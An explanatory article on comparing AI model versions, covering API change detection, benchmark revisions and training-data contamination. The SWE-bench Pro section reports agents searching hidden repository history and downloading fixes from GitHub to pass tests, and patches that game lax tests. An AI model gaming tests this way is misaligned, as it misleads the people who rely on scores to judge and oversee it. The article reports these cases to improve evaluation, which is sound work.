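Answers can vary at temperature 0 even when nobody has changed anything, because the order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it processes together. Thinking Machines showed that a language model's calculation gives the same result every time if the batch of requests is exactly the same. The variation is therefore not caused by parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers believe.

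The order of addition changes because the software tries to keep all of a chip's processor cores busy. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results, which changes the rounding.

Software that always adds numbers in the same order is slower. In a test with 1,000 requests, standard software took 26 seconds and the improved deterministic version took 42. Results can also differ between chips and software releases, so moving a model to new hardware may change some of its answers even if the weights stay the same.

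One changed answer is therefore poor evidence of a changed model. An outsider has to compare how often each answer occurs.

### Detecting a change from outside

The most obvious way to detect a change is to run the same benchmark repeatedly. DailyBench tested five models four times a day, but its creator stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that budgets and rate limits usually prevent outsiders from repeating a benchmark often enough to detect a quantized, or lower-precision, model. Accuracy scores can also miss small changes.

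Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves, whether or not they are correct. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service and the same number from a reference. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. The test then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match:

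distance = average match within the service's answers + average match within the reference's answers − 2 × average match between the two

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. The tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time to see how large it could get by chance. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) with a median probability of 77.4%. It always detected a switch to an entirely different model, except for some pairs within the Llama family, which it told apart about 75% of the time.

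In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's services all passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded the company, but the team did not share the results with any provider before publication.

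Some services also report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain more information than the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x", asked for one token and averaged each candidate token's log probability over repeated requests. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks of one service cost $0.14 a year with this method, compared with $146 for model equality testing. They watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none in OpenAI's 19 services. Of the four companies they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so those changes remain unconfirmed. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter returned probabilities.

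### One method step by step

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap test that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens are almost equally probable.

1. Send many random one-token prompts, each three times, at temperature 0. Keep those whose answers begin with different tokens. On most services, finding one takes fewer than 1,500 requests.
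2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each and record how often each first token appears.
3. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three more times.
4. For each prompt, add up the absolute differences between the old and new shares of every token, and halve the sum. Average the result over the five prompts.
5. Report a change if the average stays above a threshold.

Near-ties are useful because a low temperature magnifies small differences. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and an update shifts them to 50.25% and 49.75%. At temperature 1, nobody would notice the change. At temperature 0.001, the favoured token's probability jumps from 50% to 99.995%. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur. The paper attributes those it found to rounding and server variability, which also make answers differ at temperature 0.

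If an update makes one token win every time, the distance for that prompt goes from about 0 to 0.5. But with only three requests per prompt, an unchanged model with two equally likely tokens also returns the same token all three times in 25% of checks. All five prompts do so in the same check only 0.1% of the time, but an hourly monitor makes 8,760 checks a year and would still raise about nine false alarms. In the field test, a change counted only when the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more.

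The method was tested on nine small open models that had been altered on purpose. Accuracy is given as AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a larger distance than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The method reached 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while model equality testing needed $67 to reach 0.88. The cheaper method still scored 0.87 when the only alteration was one step of fine-tuning on a single example.

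The field test checked 53 inexpensive services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was Together AI's switch from Mistral to Ministral, which the company had listed in its public changelog. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per service a year. In a separate search, the researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 services. The method fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. It also requires control over the temperature, which OpenAI does not offer for GPT-6 Astra.

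### What an alarm does and does not establish

An alarm shows that the distribution of answers has changed, but the new answers may be better, worse or equally good. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. The probability tracker also detected a change in the text of the tokens but not in their probabilities, probably because the service had made a superficial change to how it turns tokens into text.

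A test that finds no change is also limited evidence that the model is the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers that used model equality testing, warns that a pass does not certify that a service runs the model it claims to, since the test covers only the prompts the tester tried. Mild quantization is especially hard to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods reliably detected 8-bit versions of two small models, Gemma and Mistral, even with the original weights for comparison.

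Changes that affect only some requests need many more queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number required:

queries = ln(1/*δ*) / (*ε* × *q*)

Here *ε* is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one answer from the substitute reveals it, and *δ* is the accepted risk of missing it. For a 4-bit copy of a small model and a well-chosen prompt, *q* was 0.42. If 10% of requests went to the copy, about 72 queries would give a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer. With a poorly chosen prompt, *q* was 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of 0.05. If only 0.8% of requests went to the copy, the initial share in Anthropic's routing bug, even the well-chosen prompt would need nearly 900 queries for the same chance, and false alarms would far outnumber real detections.

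To find out whether a change made the service worse, the tester has to rerun tasks that matter to users and compare each new result with the one saved before the change was detected.

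## Tests that are repaired, revised or graded differently

A test, like a model, can change while keeping the same name. This benchmark drift happens when the test's maintainers correct an answer key, extend a time limit, update the software that runs each task or replace the grader. If one model version was tested before such a change and another after it, the difference between their scores combines the effects of changes to the test and to the model.

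### The 1986 reading scores

The clearest precedent comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils to find out whether their achievement is rising or falling. Its 1986 reading results showed steep drops since 1984 for 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement for 13-year-olds. NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, called the drops "unbelievable". *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that other reading tests had shown no similar decline. NAEP held the results back.

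*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that NAEP staff ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the anomaly. They could not rule out the changes in the test itself, or estimate their effect from the data they had.

NAEP had reused questions from 1984 but changed the test around them. The 1986 assessment was the largest NAEP had conducted, covering mathematics, science, computer competence, history and literature as well as reading. Pupils took it 22 days earlier in the year and answered more background questions. *Context Effects*, a page of NAEP's technical documentation, traces the problem to item context and "speededness". Item context includes a question's position in the booklet and the questions around it. Speededness is how much the time limit affects pupils' answers.

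An expert panel examined the scores in 1988, and most members blamed the test (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). The spread between low and high scores had widened, so they suspected that the changes to the test had hurt weaker readers most. Jeanne Chall, a reading researcher at Harvard, dissented. She thought the decline was real and that schools' move away from phonics might have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds, which would also have widened the spread.

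To settle the question, NAEP ran what is called a bridge study in 1988, giving both the 1984 and 1986 tests to samples of pupils. When comparable pupils take both tests in the same year, any difference in average scores beyond chance comes from the tests. If pupils scored 5 points lower on the newer test, for example, 5 points of the earlier drop would be due to the change of test.

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988, according to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The large drops had probably appeared because pupils saw the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick and colleagues admitted that the results were "not fully understood" and advised, "When measuring change,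 do not change the measure." NAEP still leaves 1986 out of its list of trend years.

### Why an unchanged question can become easier or harder

The statistical models behind such scores assume that the chance of a right answer depends only on the pupil's ability and the question. Even a question that stays in the same booklet can break this assumption. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news rather than because pupils had improved at science.

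An AI agent's task depends on software packages, websites and a time limit, and these can change without anyone editing the task. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found 28 that needed repair. Twelve had problems because something outside the task had changed since its release. If an older model took such a task while it still worked and a newer model took it after it broke, the newer model would seem to have lost an ability.

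The most common fault was a mismatch between a task's instructions and its tests. One task asked for a faster database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay identical down to the last byte, which the instructions did not mention. Buchanan and colleagues released the repaired tasks as Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both editions. Scores moved by up to 12 points and agents by up to three places in the ranking. On average, the new scores followed this line:

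score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scored 60% on the old edition should therefore score about 64.5% on the new one. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the formula's prediction, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so repairing them did little for agents that could rarely solve hard tasks. A formula that works on average can still be several points off for a particular version.

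Time limits are also part of the test. More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in the plain Terminus-2 scaffold, but most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. An edition with longer limits can therefore raise a slow agent's score even if the agent has not improved.

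### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The first edition had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A second edition followed on 12 June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. Epoch AI puts the first edition's error rates at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, although the 19 problems corrected or removed in Tier 4 are 38% of its 50.

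A wrong answer key gives no credit for a correct answer, so it limits the score a perfect model can reach. Suppose that 40% of a test's keys are wrong, that correct answers never match a wrong key, and that the faulty problems are as hard as the others. Each model's score is then 0.6 times the share of problems it can really solve:

| Imaginary model | Problems it can solve | Score with faulty keys | Score with corrected keys |
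|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 54% | 90% |
| C | 98% | 58.8% | 98% |

Between B and C, the share of problems the model cannot solve falls from 10% to 2%. With the faulty keys, the score rises by only 4.8 points, which is about two problems on a test of 48 and could easily be chance. Someone who thinks the maximum score is 100% would conclude that progress had stalled a little above 50%.

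Mixing editions causes the opposite error. If a chart shows B's score from the faulty edition and C's from the corrected one, the score appears to rise from 54% to 98%. The real gain is 8 points, and the other 36 come from correcting the answer keys.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the second edition than on the first and ranked in a similar order. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, far more than a model could have scored on the first edition by answering every question correctly. These scores can't be compared directly with first-edition scores.

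Epoch AI lists the editions separately. For its index, which combines many benchmarks, it rescales first-edition scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%, and it uses only the second-edition score when a model has both. In the example, rescaling means dividing by 0.6, which corrects the averages but makes the standard error 1.67 times as large. Rescaling also assumes that faulty problems are no harder than sound ones. If they are harder, the rescaled old scores are too high, and later progress looks smaller than it was.

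### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

Replacing the grader can change what a test measures even when the tasks stay the same. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of patches, or code changes, that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and included GPT-5. Four maintainers of the software projects reviewed 296 of these patches and decided whether they would add them to the projects. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests.

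The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24 points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some did not properly fix the reported problem or broke other code, and others were verbose or ignored the project's standards. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review.

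The evidence about the trend is much weaker. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +20. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the automatic score.

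A smaller point increase in the merge rate than in the automatic score would not show that passing code is becoming less usable, either. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass. If the automatic score rises from 40% to 60%, the merge rate rises from 20% to 30%. The merge rate gains half as many points, although both rates have grown by 50%.

Test results and maintainers' judgments can differ more over a single version change. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but METR found minimal improvement in the share that maintainers would also accept. On many issues, the older model's patch had failed the tests, while the newer model's passed them but failed on code quality. The automatic score therefore overstated the gain in usable code. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the number that passed rose only from 60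 to 63, but the main improvement was in code quality, so the score probably understated the gain.

A rising automatic score is therefore some evidence that models produce more usable work, but it is a poor measure of how fast their work is improving. Maintainers' time is expensive, so few testers could repeat such a review for every release. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

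### Linking two editions

*Version numbers.* The easiest precaution is to label every score with the edition that produced it. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes a benchmark that has separate versions for its tasks, datasets and models, and that tests software for representing the meaning of text as numbers. Readers can tell from a label that two scores may not be comparable, but not how much the editions differ. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records five version numbers in about ten weeks. Version 1.1.0 gave models ten times as many tokens, while 1.1.2 and 1.1.3 only marked upgrades to the testing software.

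*Rerunning old models* on the revised test gives the cleanest comparison. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version of a test of office tasks and 57% on the corrected one. Without that rerun, a reader comparing a 2024 score with a 2026 score would credit those 8 points to newer models. Reruns cost money, though, and after raising the token limit, Epoch AI reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. If the lower limit had held back the older models, a chart of all the results would exaggerate progress.

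In a *bridge study*, testers can save money by running only a few models on both editions of a test and using the average difference in scores to adjust the other models' scores. This is easier with AI than in schools, because taking the first edition doesn't affect a model's score on the second. But the Terminal-Bench results show how far the difference for one model version can be from the average.

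Another way is to compare model versions only on common items, those that are the same in both editions of a test. This needs stored results for each item, and it leaves fewer items. FrontierMath has 172 unchanged problems in Tiers 1–3 but only 31 in Tier 4, where a score near 80% would have a standard error of about 7 points. Common items also have to stay secret, which limits how open a test can be. NAEP published about half of its mathematics questions after the first assessment and a third after the next one, and its shrinking stock of old questions was a major reason for a redesign in the 1980s, according to Haertel's *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016).

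Tests that share questions must also be given under the same conditions for their scores to be comparable, as the 1986 results showed. When NAEP updated its long-term trend tests in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures side by side. The results differed by only a few points, and NAEP could continue the trend line.

*Regrading stored answers.* If only the grader was wrong, testers can rescore the old answers without rerunning the model. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem and an error in the statement of another. It regraded the stored solutions to the first problem. The stored solutions to the second answered the wrong question, so Epoch AI had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%. Only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it.

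Regrading is a new measurement, so it can also contain errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, regraded stored conversations from τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test. New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 results, raising some and lowering others, and reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the telecom tasks, the software misread how four files had been recorded and replayed them without the simulated customer's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed them without a warning.

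Sometimes the grader does not run. On an airline test in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Liu found that a general-purpose scaffold often ended conversations without triggering grading. Only 51% of its runs were graded, and the rest counted as failures. Once Liu graded those runs, the scaffold, which had trailed a specialised one by 13 points, tied with it. A new model version that ends conversations differently could seem to get worse for the same reason. Liu recommends reporting the share of runs graded, naming the grader's version and publishing scores from before and after every regrade.

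### When the old version is no longer available

Developers withdraw old models from service, and outsiders then can't rerun them unless the weights are public. Stored results still allow a partial comparison. Suppose the maintainers of the fictional 500-task coding test repair 50 tasks after the old version's retirement:

| | Old version, old edition | New version, new edition |
|---|---|---|
| 450 unchanged tasks | 340 solved | 360 solved |
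| 50 repaired tasks | 10 solved | 40 solved |
| Total | 350 (70%) | 400 (80%) |

The published scores suggest a gain of 10 points. On the 450 common tasks, the new version solved 20 more than the old one, a gain of 4.4 points. The old version could have solved anywhere from 0 to 50 of the repaired tasks, so its score on the new edition would have been between 68% and 78%. That puts the gain between 2 and 12 points before allowing for chance. If the tester also kept the code the old version wrote, and a repair changed only a task's tests, running the new tests on that code narrows the range.

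A tester who knows when a model will be retired can run it on a draft of the new edition before then, and save its full answers, settings and item results. Testers can also link the two editions by running models that are still available on both, though this leaves the same uncertainty about any single retired model.

If no link between the old and new scores is good enough, the old series has to end and a new one begin. τ²-bench started a new series with release 2.0. Its results appear on a separate page from the 1.x results, with a warning not to compare the two.

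## Test questions in the training data

An unchanged test can become easier for newer models as its questions and answers spread across the internet and end up in training data. This contamination can inflate any model's score, but it is a particular problem when comparing versions, because developers usually train the newer version on more recent data, which is more likely to include the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that the apparent rate of progress on the benchmark then diverges from real progress in the skill.

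### The arithmetic

Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the items and always gets them right. If its true accuracy on the rest is *a*, then

score = *c* + *a*(1 − *c*)

| | Older version | Newer version | Measured gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress, more memorised | *a* = 60%, *c* = 5%: 62% | *a* = 60%, *c* = 20%: 68% | 6 points | 0 |
| Progress, more memorised | *a* = 60%, *c* = 5%: 62% | *a* = 70%, *c* = 20%: 76% | 14 points | 10 points |
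| Progress, equally memorised | *a* = 60%, *c* = 20%: 68% | *a* = 70%, *c* = 20%: 76% | 8 points | 10 points |

If both versions have memorised the same 20% of the items, the measured gain is smaller than the real gain, because only the other 80% can show improvement.

In the fictional coding test, the score could rise from 70% to 73% without any improvement in coding ability if the new version had memorised 50 of the 500 tasks and the old version had memorised none.

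Memorising an item raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong, so the inflation is *c*(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of items memorised and *a* is the model's true accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 90% gains 2 points from memorising 20% of the items. The formula assumes that the memorised items are as hard as the others, and the inflation is larger if they are mostly hard.

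A model can see a test question in training without memorising it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. The gain disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the text rather than learning the mathematics. Extra training on fresh data weakened the effect.

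These thresholds don't carry over to current models. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million weights and could solve practically none of the problems without contamination. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The type of test matters too, since a model must reproduce a whole solution on MATH but only has to prefer the right option on a multiple-choice test. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites earlier research in which fairly small amounts of contamination inflated scores, even when the training data contained only reworded test questions.

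### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

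OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The audit found material flaws in 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining 7 had other flaws.

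The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the whole benchmark would be flawed.

If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and we would expect progress to slow around 80%. But in April 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which requires passing at least 51 of the 82. The model may have used each project's conventions to guess what the tests required, or it may have known the original fixes.

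OpenAI had seen signs of such knowledge in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, about as much as the whole six-month rise, though earlier models may have solved some of them too.

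### What recalled answers prove

To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal them. GPT-5 could vary the prompts and write the first words of the other model's answer. One AI judge rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the information itself.

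All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of a problem description and wrote the fix, including the exact condition the fix added. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned the description and the fix.

A model could hardly guess the exact wording of a comment, so these answers are strong evidence that the models were trained on the fixes. The fixes may have come from the projects' public code rather than a copy of the benchmark, but either would help the models on the test. The answers don't show how much this raised the scores, because a model may reproduce a fix it could have worked out anyway. OpenAI states that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data, but doesn't say how much more likely, or what share of the 500 tasks each model could recall. It also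 probed models from three companies. Comparing versions would require running the same probes on an older and a newer model from one company.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured recall across the benchmark. Experts revealed each problem description gradually, from general to specific, and checked whether the model produced task-specific details it had not yet received. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it could sometimes have inferred from general knowledge of the project.

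A simpler method works for ordinary questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes giving a model the first 60% of a problem and checking whether it can complete the text exactly or answer correctly without the rest.

A model may have seen a test item during training even if it can't recall the item. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) tested memorisation detectors on models with known contamination. The detectors were nearly perfect for items that appeared many times in the training data but poor for items that appeared only a few times.

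### The replacement: SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI's launch announcement for the successor benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), promised "code that models have not yet seen". OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, after its probes found fewer and milder cases of recall than on the predecessor and no model reproduced a complete fix. But the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July.

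OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. Some tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, while others raise them by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers chose lax tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

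Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, had already reported similar problems. According to VentureBeat, the company drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an AI judge decide whether the patches worked. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong.

Agents could also find the answers during the test. Each task gives the agent a copy of a software project as it was before the repair, but many copies still contained the project's later history, including the repair. The AI developer Poolside noticed this when a model in training improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, reaching about 64%. Adams, Patankar and Martin explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the jump looked suspicious because other benchmarks showed no similar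 gain. The model had learned to search the history for the solution. CAIS found the same exploit in its test runs, along with agents downloading repaired code from the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, but warned that other copies of the benchmark might still allow both methods.

Looking up an answer during a test is different from having seen it in training, but it can distort a version comparison in the same way, because newer versions may be better at finding answers. Cursor's tests of Claude models at max effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in nine programming languages, show how large the distortion can be. The figures come from Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*:

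| | Standard setup | History hidden, internet restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| Gain from 4.6 to 4.8 | 14.83 points | 5.97 points |

About 60% of the apparent gain disappeared when Cursor restricted internet access. Part of that loss may come from blocking legitimate uses, such as reading documentation. The restriction had much less effect on the comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because their scores fell by similar amounts at xhigh effort (3.8 and 3.4 points).

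Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) released *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revised edition with 642 tasks, in October 2026. They repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, deleted the repositories' later history and cut off all internet access except the connection to the model. During the revision, a leading model copied fixes from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for about 16 percentage points on the original benchmark.

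Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the new edition. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions do not prevent memorisation, since the public fixes are older than the models. The tests also accept some wrong patches. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that auditors looking for such patches found them for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was a table of the 16 queries in the test instead of a program that could rewrite any query. Dan and colleagues recommend the edition as a regression test, because a new version's failure on a task that all recent systems solve deserves investigation. A pass is weaker evidence, since a version that has memorised the fix could still pass after becoming worse at programming.

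### Finding and removing suspect items

A developer can search its training data for test items, which outsiders usually can't do. Anthropic searched the training data of Claude Mythos Preview for CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts in scientific papers, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs, even though it had filtered out the test's images. For MMMU-Pro, which uses images from textbooks and exams, it found a large fraction of the images and decided not to publish a score. A text search can miss reworded copies, and finding the answers in the data doesn't show how much they helped the model.

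A tester can estimate how much test questions in the training data affect a comparison between versions by removing the suspect items for both versions and recalculating the scores. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on three SWE-bench tests. A Claude model compared each patch with the original fix and estimated the probability that the solution came from memory. It looked for signs such as identical comments, and ignored similarities that would be expected from any competent programmer. Anthropic removed a task for all the models if even one attempt by any of them looked suspicious.

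| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 9.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 points |

The gains shrank by at most 3.5 points at a threshold that removed 8–15% of each test. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at other thresholds, until so few tasks remained that the scores became erratic. Memorisation therefore probably explains only a small part of this improvement, although Anthropic's results suggest that Mythos Preview had memorised some hard tasks that the older models couldn't solve. The filter would miss cases where a model remembered the idea behind a fix but wrote it its own way.

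### Twin tests and disguised code

A twin test is a set of new questions that closely match those of an existing test in content and difficulty. If a model scores much higher on the original than on the twin, it has probably memorised some of the original. An early example is GSM1k, which researchers wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems.

Anthropic altered the question or the image in 100 CharXiv items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Most of the original answers were in Claude's training data, but they seem to have given it little advantage. The altered items may have been slightly easier, which would hide some memorisation, and 100 items are too few to rule out a small effect.

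Comparing two versions on the same twin largely avoids the problem of the twin being easier or harder than the original test. Suppose an older version scores 62% on the original and a newer one scores 68%, but both score 63% on a twin that is 3 points easier. Their equal scores on the twin show no improvement, even though neither version's true accuracy on the original is known. A tester can therefore use the gain on the twin to estimate real progress, as long as the difference in difficulty affects both versions equally.

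Writing new software tasks is expensive, so Chen and colleagues disguised the existing ones in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The share of tasks solved fell for all four models:

| | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
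| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the clearest signs of recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 on the original tasks and slightly lower on the disguised ones, but both gaps are small enough to be chance. Among the three models tested on each kind of change separately, new names lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the descriptions lowered scores by at most 2 points, so a tester who only paraphrases the questions would miss most of the effect.

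The disguise might have made the tasks harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, which the model could not have seen in training. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, but a quarter of 19 is only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a loss that small. The drops in the table also include the loss of legitimate knowledge, since a programmer who knows Django well would also work more slowly if somebody renamed everything in it.

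### New items and private items

The surest protection is to use test questions written after the developer collected the training data. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad began on 21 March, after Claude Opus 4.8's training data ended. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 on it, compared with 69.3 for the previous version. Contamination cannot explain that gain, but the olympiad has only six problems, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gain would be on other mathematics.

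For a comparison between versions, the items have to be newer than the training data of both. Dates can also help to diagnose contamination in an existing test:

- Items from before the older version's cutoff (the date its training data ends) may be familiar to both versions.
- Items from between the two cutoffs may be familiar only to the newer version.
- Items from after the newer version's cutoff should be unfamiliar to both.

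If the newer version's lead is much larger on items published between the two models' training cutoffs than on items published after both, contamination is a likely cause. The newer version's more recent knowledge could produce the same pattern, for example on questions about new software, and the latest items may differ in difficulty. A test that was new for Opus 4.8 may be in its successor's training data, so testers have to keep writing or collecting new items.

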